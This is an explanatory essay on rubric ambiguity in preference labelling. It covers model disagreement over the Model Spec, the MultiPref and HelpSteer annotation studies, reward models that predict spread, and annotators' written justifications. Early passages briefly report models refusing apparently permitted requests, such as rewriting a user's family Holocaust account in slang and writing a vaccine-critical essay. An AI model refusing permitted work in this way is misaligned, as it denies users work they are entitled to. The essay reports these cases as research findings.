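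A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model wrote a detailed one. The o3 judge passed the curriculum because it contained no false statements. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it on the grounds that leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. The rule about factual accuracy doesn't clearly cover deliberate omissions.

In another case, a user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang, and the model refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the refusal as a reasonable way to push back in the user's interest. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because the Spec lets users transform material they supply. No judge was consistently the strictest from case to case, so a simple difference in severity probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

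### Why a split points to the wording

OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec. If a passage clearly requires one kind of answer, training should push all the models towards it, but if the passage supports several kinds, the training signals will be inconsistent and the models may answer differently. Wide disagreement among models trained on the same rules is therefore a reason to check whether those rules are ambiguous.

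All five answers failed more often when they varied more. This strengthens the argument, because a varied set should be more likely than a uniform one to include a compliant answer if the Spec allows one. In some of those scenarios, perhaps no answer could have satisfied every rule.

Another possible explanation is that difficult requests can make models both disagree and break clear rules, particularly when some of the models are smaller "mini" versions. Even at the highest level of disagreement, at least one answer passed in about 90% of scenarios, so the Spec may often have been clear enough to follow. Disagreement between models is a good way to choose which passages to read, but someone still has to read them to judge whether they are unclear.

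Agreement between models also doesn't prove that the wording is sound. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think this contradicts passages in the Spec about presenting views from across the spectrum of opinion, and an example in which the assistant writes a business plan for a tobacco company without moralising. The models presumably gave more weight to factual accuracy. A developer who read only the scenarios where models disagreed would have missed this conflict.

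The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may interpret the same text more consistently. The tests also used the 11 April 2025 version of the Spec. OpenAI updates it often, as Ahmed and colleagues note, and may since have fixed particular contradictions. The method works on any version of the Spec and on ordinary rubrics. A developer could have several models apply a rubric to the same pairs, then read the pairs on which they disagree. Disagreements among human annotators are harder to interpret because they can also come from carelessness or differences in taste.

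### Removing discretion or structuring it

Legal philosophers have long argued about cases that the written law doesn't settle. H. L. A. Hart held that general rules will always leave some cases open, because lawmakers can't foresee every situation, and that judges then have to use discretion. Ronald Dworkin replied that principles still bind judges when no rule settles the case. For Dworkin, principles have weight, unlike rules, which either apply or don't, and a judge has to work out which decision best fits the principles as a whole.

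On Hart's view, when an unranked rubric favours Letter A on one criterion and Letter B on another, the choice is open until someone makes it. Dworkin's view is that the annotator should ask which letter better fits the rubric's purpose and earlier decisions. Neither view supports the idea that a long enough list of criteria would make judgement unnecessary, and the trade-off between silence and conflict is another reason to doubt it. Buyl and colleagues conclude that discretion in labelling is unavoidable and needs structure. Drawing on Dworkin, they require decisions to rest on a consistent reading of the principles, and drawing on Hart, they require similar cases to be treated alike.

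Preference labelling usually lacks the means courts have to meet those demands. Judges give reasons, other courts can review them, and precedents build up slowly enough for someone to correct a bad one. An annotator who chooses Letter A usually records only the choice, and a trained model can repeat its effect across millions of conversations before anyone questions it. Buyl and colleagues therefore want datasets to record the reasons for such decisions as well as the decisions.

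## Telling an unclear rubric from a mistake or a difference in taste

Someone asks a chatbot whether a gold or a silver necklace is the better gift. One answer discusses factors to consider, such as style and personal preference, in 356 words. The other says in 53 words that it depends on the person's taste. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better.

When annotators split between a long answer and a short one, the vote doesn't show a developer whether anything went wrong, or what. An annotator may have skimmed the long answer and misjudged it. The rubric may not specify how long an answer should be. Or some people may want a list of considerations while others want a quick reply. A new rule about length would help if the rubric is unclear, but it wouldn't correct a careless annotator, and it would override a real difference in taste.

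### Ten causes of divided votes

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found the necklace pair in MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. They also studied HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. Previously, only the combined labels were public for both datasets, but the datasets' creators let the researchers publish the individual ones.

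MultiPref's annotators marked one answer as slightly or significantly better, or called a tie. HelpSteer2's annotators scored both answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a difference of one point as a slight preference and a larger difference as significant. They counted a pair of answers as diverging if annotators preferred different answers, unless every preference was slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

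Carelessness alone could produce figures of this size. If four annotators all think the same answer is better, but each records the wrong one 10% of the time, at least one will disagree with the others on about 34% of pairs. The definition excludes some of those pairs, but we still can't tell from the percentages how much of the disagreement is real.

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

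| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals: what the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
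| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

In one pair with an open prompt, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer the model introduced itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command line and waited. Both are fair readings of the request. The answers in another pair differed in complexity. The user had overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and wanted an explanation, and one answer brought in the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics. The two zeros for refusals may be due to the prompts, since some of MultiPref's prompts come from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

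The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, and that more than 75% involve matters such as length, complexity or the interpretation of an unclear prompt. That is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the texts. Almost any two answers differ in length or format, so a reader can find a reasonable explanation for a disagreement that was actually caused by a careless click. The last row doesn't count careless clicks either, because it covers faults in the answers, which some annotators may have missed or taken less seriously than others did. A stronger test would be to check whether the same differences are less common in pairs on which annotators agreed.

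The categories also leave some room for interpretation. Three of the researchers independently assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as a match. On a measure that gives credit for partial matches, agreement was 0.68 and 0.62.

Even a correct category may not tell a developer what to do. Annotators who disagree about length may have different tastes, or may be waiting for someone to tell them how long an answer should be. One way to find out is to change something and see whether the disagreement goes away:

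1. Show the same annotators the pair again after a few days, with their first choices hidden and the answers in the opposite order. A slip tends to change.
2. Add a rule that covers the pair, and have new annotators judge it along with similar pairs. A rubric gap tends to close.
3. If the split persists, describe the user and what they need. If annotators now agree, they had probably been imagining different users. If they still disagree, the likeliest explanation is taste.

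Each step can mislead, and the evidence for them comes from separate studies, several of which didn't involve choosing between two answers.

### Asking the same annotator again

Suppose four annotators split evenly over the necklace answers, then judge them a second time. If they were all guessing, about half would switch sides. If two firmly wanted detail and two firmly wanted brevity, few would switch.

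People are less consistent than this test ideally requires. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so they didn't have to guess what the user wanted. When ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, they preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The figure was 74% where they had first called an answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons, this difference could be chance.

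When an annotator compares the same two answers again and changes their choice, this is weak evidence of a mistake, because a conscientious annotator may also waver between two close answers. An unchanged choice doesn't prove that the annotator thought it through either, since someone who misunderstood the question the first time may misunderstand it again. A developer learns more from several annotators' second choices than from one person's.

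The second showing also has to use the same task. Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same students score answers one at a time and compare them in pairs. A student's two scores implied the same choice as that student's direct comparison only 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as a separate choice. Two different students agreed about as often in the direct comparisons.

The students also disagreed on mostly different pairs in the two tasks. Dsouza and Kovatchev marked a pair as ambiguous if two students' ratings were at least three points apart, then measured the overlap between the two tasks' ambiguous pairs. It was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets, so a split vote doesn't necessarily reflect a permanent property of the pair.

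When annotators rate the same items consistently but disagree with one another, mistakes are a less likely explanation. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale. Some pairs came up again after a long delay, in reverse order, and every second rating was within one point of the first. Agreement between annotators was much lower, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 for similarity of form and only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Each annotator apparently had a fairly steady idea of what "similar in meaning" meant, but these ideas differed between annotators. The study also included pairs of identical answers, which show whether annotators are paying attention.

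Annotators sometimes agree more when they score the same texts a second time. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were. On a subset of 250 texts, the correlations between annotators' first scores ranged from −0.24 to 0.15. When two annotators scored these texts again, the correlation between their new scores was 0.68, higher than the correlation between either annotator's new and old scores. They also changed their scores most where they had first disagreed most. They may have read more carefully the second time, or they may have developed a more similar understanding of the scale. If the second explanation is right, they had closed a gap in the instructions without anyone writing a rule, and a developer who treated every change as a corrected mistake would miss that gap.

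### Adding a rule or some context

*Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested whether different kinds of uncertainty respond to different remedies. Annotators rated how similar two words were, or how toxic an online comment was, by marking a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single one. A wide range means that the annotator is unsure, while ranges in different places mean that annotators disagree. Chen and Zhang call the first problem ambiguity, meaning one person's uncertainty about an item. This differs from ambiguity in a criterion, which can leave two people confident in opposite answers.

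On a scale from 0 to 1, they calculate one annotator's agreement with another as:

agreement = overlap / width of own range − width of other range

The last term is roughly the overlap to expect if the other range were placed at random. If one annotator marks 0.2 to 0.4 and another marks 0.6 to 0.8, both are fairly sure and they disagree, so nothing overlaps and agreement is −0.2. If they mark 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.9, they are unsure but their views are compatible. The overlap is 0.4, which is about 0.67 of each range's width, so agreement is 0.67 minus 0.6, or about 0.07.

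Each task had 50 items. Chen and Zhang first collected ratings without either remedy, then recruited new annotators to rate the same items with one of the two. The first remedy was context, either a sentence using the word or the comment that the toxic-sounding one replied to. The second was a set of rules. Other annotators discussed disputed items in groups of two or three and agreed on general guidelines, and the researchers added five or six of these to the instructions.

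For the tenth of items with the most individual uncertainty, context reduced that uncertainty by 21% for word pairs and 26% for comments. For the tenth with the most disagreement, the new rules reduced disagreement by 22% for word pairs and 11% for comments. Part of each drop may have occurred because extreme measurements tend to be less extreme when repeated, and a tenth is only five items per task. But the new rules did not significantly reduce uncertainty on the most uncertain items, nor did context significantly reduce disagreement on the most disputed ones, although new annotators had rated those items too.

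The new rules also made individual annotators less sure about the most disputed word pairs. One rule said that opposites such as light and dark count as similar, and Chen and Zhang suggest that rules like this gave annotators more relationships to consider. The rules produced no significant improvement when applied to every item. Some, such as one about statements on policies, were too narrow to help much, and others, such as one calling condescending statements likely to be toxic, left room for new disputes.

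Chen and Zhang then simulated a targeted procedure that used context for the most uncertain items and rules for the most disputed of the remaining items. Average uncertainty and disagreement both fell, but not significantly. Most items received neither context nor rules, so a large change was unlikely. The experiment supports matching the remedy to the problem on the worst items, but doesn't show that doing so improves a whole dataset.

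For the necklace pair, the context might be that the user is standing in a shop and has to decide quickly. A rule might be that casual questions need short answers unless the user asks for detail. A developer should try the rule on other casual questions, because a rule that settles only this pair does little to fill the gap in the rubric.

A rule can also make annotators agree without removing the cause of their disagreement. If the developer tells them to prefer the shorter answer, they will probably all choose the 53-word one, even if half of them would rather read the other. Their agreement shows only that they can apply the rule. The developer can check whether their tastes still differ by asking them separately which answer the rule favours and which they would rather receive.

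### Enforcing one reading or recording many

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that shows how much the question and the rules matter. Three groups of 20 annotators labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What annotators received | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
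| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The first two kappas are so low because one label was much more common than the other, which makes chance agreement high. Asking annotators about criteria instead of their feelings made no difference until they had detailed guidelines. With only a short definition, they seem to have fallen back on their own views, and they disagreed about much the same posts as the first group. Choosing between two whole answers involves more qualities than deciding whether a post is hateful, so guidelines may raise agreement less for that task.

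Röttger and colleagues argue that whoever collects labels should choose between a prescriptive project, which enforces one reading of the criteria, and a descriptive project, which records annotators' different views.

Enforcing one reading suits a developer who needs a model to behave consistently, for instance in applying a content policy. It also makes disagreement easier to act on, because a split means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work. Other people can criticise the chosen view because it is written down. But somebody has to choose the reading, and people outside the majority may have no say. Röttger and colleagues also note that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation.

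The case for recording many views is strongest when more than one answer is reasonable. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that developers shouldn't discard such variation, because it is information. People who disagree can each be sure of their view. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators judged how one sentence bears on the truth of another, and could choose several labels if they were unsure. They chose only one in 83% of responses, so most of the variation came from differences between people rather than doubt within each person. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reports a case study in which annotators' stable tendencies explained disagreement better than unclear items alone did.

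But a descriptive project needs many more annotators. Röttger and colleagues cite one that collected toxicity ratings from 641 people but could cover only 15 texts. Three or four annotators per pair can show that people differ, but not how common each view is among users. A descriptive project also has no official right answer to help tell an unusual opinion from a mistake, so it matters more to repeat some pairs and check that annotators are paying attention.

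Röttger and colleagues mainly criticize projects that do neither. Annotators apply their own views because the instructions are loose, and the developer then treats the labels as if they reflected one standard. Preference labelling often works this way. Anthropic let its annotators largely decide what "helpful" meant, but a reward model trained on their choices still gives each answer a single score.

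A developer doesn't have to make the same choice for every criterion. Settling on one reading makes sense for the doubtful claim about rent in the landlord letters, because a tenant could lose their home over it. It is harder to justify for the necklace answers, where the worst outcome is that someone reads 300 unnecessary words.

### What a majority vote does to a reward model

Developers who collect several labels for a pair often keep only the majority's choice. In MultiPref, a 3–1 vote then looks the same as a 4–0 vote. HelpSteer2's original release left out pairs with high disagreement altogether.

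Majority voting can also make a preference look stronger than it is. Suppose each annotator has a 75% chance of preferring the longer of two answers to a casual question. With four independent annotators, the longer answer wins the vote 74% of the time, loses 5% of the time and ties 21% of the time. If the developer drops the ties, the longer answer wins about 94% of the remaining pairs. A reward model that learns from those pairs will predict a 94% chance that an annotator prefers the longer answer, when the actual chance is 75%.

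Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on both datasets, using either the majority's choice or every annotator's label. They then measured each model's confidence in the answer it scored higher, using pairs left out of training. A confidence of 50% would mean the model gave both answers the same score.

| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, every label | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, every label |
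|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator rejected the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Diverging | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |
| Most annotators called a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |

The models trained on majority choices were almost as confident about pairs on which annotators disagreed as about pairs on which they agreed, and on MultiPref they were slightly more confident about the disputed pairs. Training on every label lowered their confidence in disputed pairs, as expected if majority voting exaggerates preferences. But it also lowered their confidence in the agreed pairs, so the models still barely distinguished the two.

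In principle, a Bradley-Terry model trained on every label should predict close to 50% when annotators are evenly split. To do that on a new pair, it has to detect from the text that people will disagree, and it can only represent this by giving the two answers similar scores. A score near the middle could belong to an answer that everyone finds passable or to one that half the annotators love and half dislike. If the other answer scores much lower, the model will firmly favour the middle-scoring answer, whether or not annotators are divided over it.

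### Lukewarm coffee

Averaging can also produce a result that nobody wanted. Dumoulin and colleagues imagine two annotators giving feedback on coffee, one who likes it iced and one who likes it hot. Each comparison goes to one of them at random, and nobody records which.

If one annotator ranks iced coffee first, lukewarm second and hot third, another ranks them in reverse, and each supplies half the labels, every pair splits evenly. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives all three coffees the same score. Lukewarm coffee looks as good as either annotator's favourite, although neither would choose it first.

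Dumoulin and colleagues simulated this with a continuous range of coffee temperatures. The trained model mostly served lukewarm coffee and rarely chose a temperature that either annotator liked. They repeated the experiment with a language model and two simulated annotators, one favouring short sentences and the other long ones. After training on a mixture of their choices, the model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either of the models that simulated the annotators.

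They also tried a single simulated annotator that liked both short and long sentences but not medium ones, and this time the model learned to write both kinds. The earlier problem therefore came from treating two people with opposite tastes as one person, not from having more than one kind of good answer.

Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two tastes in the coffee simulation without knowing who had made each choice, but the same method failed on the sentences. A developer can make tastes easier to separate by storing an anonymous identifier for the labeller with each label.

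A compromise answer of about 200 words to the necklace question might satisfy both groups or neither. The developer can't tell which from the labels on the original pair, so they would have to show annotators that answer too.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried to preserve the disagreement by having a reward model predict both an average score, μ, and a spread, σ, for each answer. The difference between two answers' scores has an average of μ_A − μ_B and a spread equal to the square root in Thurstone's law. During training, they set the correlation between the two scores higher when more annotators called the pair a tie. They counted a difference between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie, a larger difference of up to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything beyond that as a significant preference.

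Suppose answer A's average is 0.5 higher than B's. If the spread of the difference is 0.5, the model predicts that 50% of annotators will prefer A, 48% will call a tie and 2% will prefer B. If the spread is 2, it still predicts 50% for A, but 31% for B and 19% for a tie. The gap between the averages is the same in both cases, so only the spread shows that the second is divisive.

For HelpSteer2, the researchers also trained a model to predict how many annotators would give an answer each score from 1 to 5. The model classifies an answer as divisive if it predicts both 1s and 5s.

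Each reward model was tested on how often it predicted individual annotators' choices and how well it identified divided pairs, meaning those with significant preferences on both sides. The second measure is roughly the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen undivided one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref, choices predicted | MultiPref, finding divided pairs | HelpSteer2, choices predicted | HelpSteer2, finding divided pairs |
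|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Average and spread | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution over scores 1 to 5 | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Models that predicted a spread were no less accurate than the single-score models and, unlike them, were better than chance at finding divided pairs. But 0.615 is a modest result. A developer who used this model to choose pairs for review would find more disputes than by picking at random, but would still miss many and read plenty of pairs that annotators agreed on.

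Training on ties and strengths of preference seems to have helped. An earlier method for training this kind of model, which ignores both and treats the two answers' scores as independent, predicted only 53.3% of choices on MultiPref and scored 0.549 at finding divided pairs. Forcing annotators to pick a winner would therefore remove information that the newer method can use.

The spread of scores doesn't explain why people disagree, so a developer would still have to work out whether a pair of answers needs a rule. If the developer rewards answers only for their average score, the spread also has no effect on the trained chatbot, and training would still allow compromise answers that nobody wants. The researchers suggest removing divisive pairs from training or handling them separately.

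### When a model judge picks a side

Developers who replace annotators with a model judge face the same problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave a language model a widely used set of judging instructions and counted how often it picked a winner. On MultiPref, it picked one for 73.1% of the pairs on which annotators agreed and 73.8% of the pairs on which they diverged. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 64.6% and 57.3%.

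When annotators were divided between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge preferred the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. In a separate test with unclear prompts, it gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to answers that asked the user to clarify. Either approach can be reasonable, so a model may score badly for following its developer's policy of asking for clarification.

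Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for this problem in WildBench, a test in which a model judges chatbots' answers to real users' requests. They used their reward model to find the 50 prompts with the most divisive answers, then read them. In 21, the disagreement was about whether to comply or refuse, and WildBench's judge preferred compliance every time. Another eight prompts were open to several readings. At least one chatbot asked for clarification on six of those, and the answer that asked lost in five of the six.

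One recommendation is to leave divisive prompts out of general tests of ability. That would stop a test from penalising a reasonable policy, but the test would no longer check whether a chatbot follows the policy its developer chose. A developer who has settled on one reading can keep those prompts in a separate test and tell the judge which reading to apply.

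## What annotators write about hard cases

A reward model that predicts a spread of scores can find some of the pairs on which people disagree, but a developer has to ask them why. Many projects have annotators write a note about each choice or flag pairs that seem faulty.

### What a note can add to a label

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA had annotators score the paired answers in HelpSteer2, compare them, and justify each choice in writing. One sample justification in the guidelines concerns a prompt that asks for four ways to increase oxygen, listed with lower-case letters. The annotator gives two reasons that anyone can check against the text: the losing answer used a capital "D" and made mistakes about respiration.

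Another sample compares two short answers about the benefits of renewable energy. The annotator chose the label "better", which annotators were supposed to use when one answer is clearly better. But in the justification, the annotator wrote that the answers take different angles and only that "one could consider" the first better because it has more information. A developer who saw only the label would not know about this doubt.

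An annotator can also name the criterion on which the preferred answer did worse. In Mercor's example, an accurate but somewhat harmful answer beats a less accurate, less harmful one. From a note about that trade-off, the developer learns that the criteria conflicted and how one annotator settled the conflict. Finally, an annotator can report a fault in the pair itself, such as an answer that breaks off halfway.

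### Flagging a pair and still choosing

*Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually precise rules for reporting faults. Its test, Ekphrasis, has language models describe ideas for images. Annotators compare two descriptions on one quality at a time (usefulness, expressiveness or novelty) and choose A, B or a tie.

The annotators see a checklist for each quality, but they must use it only as a cue. They can't just choose the description that satisfies more items, because the items don't have equal weight. They can choose a tie when both descriptions are similarly strong or weak, or when their advantages cancel out, but not to express uncertainty when one description has a clear advantage.

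Annotators can also flag a comparison for later review. A flag is neither a fourth label nor a substitute for a tie, so an annotator who flags a comparison still chooses A, B or a tie where possible, and explains the flag in a short note such as "visual field truncated". Reasons to flag include:

- a missing or cut-off description
- an ambiguous brief
- a checklist that doesn't match the task
- a translation problem
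- two descriptions that seem to be duplicates
- a clue to which model wrote a description

Annotators are not allowed to flag a comparison just because it is difficult or close, or because they dislike a style. This keeps the reviewers' list short and stops annotators from using flags to avoid hard choices, but it also leaves some rubric gaps unreported. For example, if one idea suits the audience and another suits the medium, an annotator who thinks these advantages cancel out will record a tie, and the rules don't require an explanation.

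Three annotators judged each of 720 comparisons. They were unanimous on 62.5%, and at least two called a tie on 115. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.596. These results don't show how much the flagging rules helped, because Luo and colleagues didn't have the same comparisons judged without those rules.

They also had annotators review part of the rubric directly. A program had derived the checklist's novelty items from ideas that many models repeated for the same brief, such as using leaves to suggest calm. Annotators checked 300 of these items for faults, including wording that wasn't visual enough and details that the repeated ideas didn't support. By majority vote, they accepted 86, asked for revisions to 153 and rejected 58, with no majority on the other three. A developer can therefore find many faults by asking annotators to review the rubric, as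 well as by using the flags they raise while comparing answers.

### The justifications in HelpSteer

For HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators first scored each answer on five qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, then chose the better answer and explained their choice in a free-text box. They could reject both answers as invalid, but Wang and colleagues didn't allow ties because they wanted annotators to look closely at small differences.

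The instructions largely let annotators decide how to write their justifications, and 7.6% of justifications never stated which answer was better overall. Some listed the strengths and weaknesses of each answer, some compared the answers on only one quality, and some called the answers equal, although the form had no such option. Wang and colleagues discarded all of these because they wanted a standard format that a program could read.

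Discarding these justifications makes sense for training a model, but a developer looking for rubric gaps should read them before the others. An annotator who had to pick a winner but wrote that the answers were equal has reported that the label is misleading. A justification that lists strengths of both answers but gives no verdict may come from an annotator who saw a conflict and had no rule for settling it.

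*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied stricter rules to a larger dataset of 40,476 pairs. Unlike in Ekphrasis, annotators flagged unsuitable tasks and did not rate them. They could flag a task because it asked for legal advice. If an annotator thought the tenant's request did so, the landlord letters would be dropped from the dataset without a label.

For tasks they did rate, annotators explained each answer's helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words, without mentioning the other answer. They then justified their preference in 10 to 50 words, avoiding vague statements and starting with a set sentence such as "@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2". That sentence is eight words long and repeats the label, so a 10-word justification has two words left for the reason.

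The shorter justifications mention fewer qualities. The table shows how many contain at least one word associated with each quality, such as "accurate" for correctness.

| | HelpSteer2-Preference | HelpSteer3-Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 483 characters | 215 characters |
| Correctness | 67.7% | 49.4% |
| Coherence | 66.5% | 49.5% |
| Verbosity | 46.5% | 31.2% |
| Helpfulness | 39.2% | 16.5% |

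These counts miss reasons that annotators expressed in other words. A longer note isn't necessarily more useful. An annotator who praises an answer for being accurate, clear and concise hasn't said which of these qualities decided the choice.

Both projects also removed pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. Wang and colleagues reason that such a pair may be too subjective, or that some annotators may have missed something important. The annotators' justifications can help distinguish these cases. If one annotator points out an invented fact that the others don't mention, the others probably missed it. If all of them describe the same difference but value it differently, the rubric may need a rule about it.

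### Training on the reasons

Annotators' written reasons did not clearly improve reward models. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained one model to write a justification and then a verdict, and another to give only the verdict. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model can identify the better of two answers, the model that wrote justifications scored 88.1% and the verdict-only model scored 90.0%.

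Within that average, the model that wrote justifications did slightly better on difficult general conversations (82.2% against 80.0%) but worse on mathematics and code (84.9% against 90.9%). Most of the justifications concerned general conversation, so the model may have learned explanations that don't carry over to code. The experiment used only about 6,600 pairs, and Wang and colleagues say more structured notes might give a different result. With the later dataset, they trained models that wrote critiques, but rewarded them for predicting annotators' scores and rankings, not for matching the annotators' explanations.

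Even when annotators' comments are a poor training signal, they can help people improve the rubric. If 20 annotators mention the same missing rule, a developer can add it without training a model. Researchers have also collected justifications that models can use to learn rubrics for research reports.

### A form for a useful note

A developer looking for rubric gaps could replace the free-text box with a few short fields. Suppose annotators must choose the more helpful and accurate letter, but the rubric doesn't rank those criteria. The invented notes below show how two annotators might fill in the form for the landlord letters.

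| Field | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Letter A, slightly better | Letter A, slightly better |
| Deciding difference | Letter B claims that the tenant may lawfully stop paying rent | Letter A asks for the repair in four sentences, while Letter B takes a page |
| Rule relied on | "accurate" | none |
| Best point of the other letter | It gives the date the boiler broke, which is more helpful | It gives the date the boiler broke, which is more helpful |
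| What would reverse the choice | Removing the claim about rent from Letter B | Cutting Letter B to four sentences |

The annotators gave the same label but reported different problems. The first relied on accuracy and acknowledged that Letter B was more helpful, so two of the rubric's criteria conflict on this pair. The second preferred a short letter, although the rubric doesn't mention length, so the developer has to decide whether length should count.

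If annotators write "none" and can't name a criterion that favours either letter, the rubric probably has no criterion that decides the pair. If two annotators cite the same rule for opposite choices, the rule may be ambiguous, or one of them may have misread a letter.

Asking annotators which rule they relied on also shows when they used a tie-breaker. Both HelpSteer projects told annotators to slightly prefer the shorter answer if they considered the two tied. A label for the shorter answer could therefore mean that the annotator wanted brevity, or that they saw no difference and followed the instruction.

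The last field lets the developer test the explanation. The developer can remove the claim about rent from Letter B, leave the rest unchanged and show the new pair to other annotators. If many more of them choose Letter B, the claim was probably affecting choices. If the share choosing it barely changes, the first annotator may have given a reason that sounded right but had little effect.

A separate box for faults, using the Ekphrasis rules, would keep cut-off answers from being mistaken for gaps in the rubric.

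### People can misreport their reasons

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often don't know what caused their judgements. In one study, presented as a consumer survey, passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have influenced them, almost everyone denied it.

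Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in such cases give a reason that seems plausible for that kind of choice, such as the quality of the material, rather than looking inwards and finding the cause. They accepted that a reported reason can be correct, especially when the real cause is easy to notice and seems plausible.

Preference labels can have a similar problem. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that the answer annotators read last made a stronger impression. Judging by the stocking example, annotators' notes won't show which explanation is right, but having them compare the same pairs in the opposite order would.

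Annotators may also be influenced by qualities they rarely mention. When a language model classified the justifications, it labelled only 5.9% as discussing stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their guidance kept annotators focused on substance. It may have, but annotators who had learned that they should judge on substance might also cite correctness to explain a choice influenced by a persuasive tone.

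Instructions can shape what annotators mention. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators who judged code mentioned verbosity more often than those who judged general answers, and Wang and colleagues think this is because the code instructions told them to check for comments. The annotators may have cared more about comments or may only have repeated the instructions' wording.

Identical stockings are an extreme case because there is no real difference to report. The landlord letters differ in ways any annotator can point to, so a reason such as the claim about rent is more credible. Annotators' notes are probably least reliable when two answers are nearly alike, as they are in many cases the rubric doesn't cover.

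### Giving reasons can change the choice

In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler tested whether explaining a preference changes it. Forty-nine students tasted five strawberry jams, which the researchers chose from 45 that trained tasters had already ranked for the magazine *Consumer Reports*. The five had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th.

Before rating the jams, one group wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the other group answered questions about an unrelated subject. The average correlation between a student's ratings and the experts' ranking was 0.11 in the group that gave reasons and 0.55 in the other group.

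Wilson and Schooler argue that people who analyse their reasons focus on features that are easy to put into words, even if those features had little to do with their first reaction, and then adjust their preference to fit. An annotator might prefer one letter for its tone, be unable to describe that tone, and switch to the other letter because the first one's missing date is easier to explain. This fits Sadler's view that markers can recognise some qualities they can't put into words.

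The experiment doesn't prove that the students who gave reasons were wrong, because people may like jams that experts dislike. But a developer who wants to know users' ordinary reactions should worry if asking for reasons changes them.

By contrast, Tyler McDonnell, Matthew Lease and colleagues found in *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016) that online workers judged whether web pages were relevant to a search more reliably when they had to copy a short passage from the page that supported their judgement. The study covered about 10,000 judgements, and the requirement took experienced workers almost no extra time.

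The two results can both be right because the tasks differ. A page often contains evidence of its relevance, and a worker who has to copy a passage must look for that evidence. People rating jam have no text to quote. Annotators should therefore probably quote the text when judging whether an answer contains a mistake or follows an instruction. Requiring an explanation is riskier when they are judging tone, style or overall quality.

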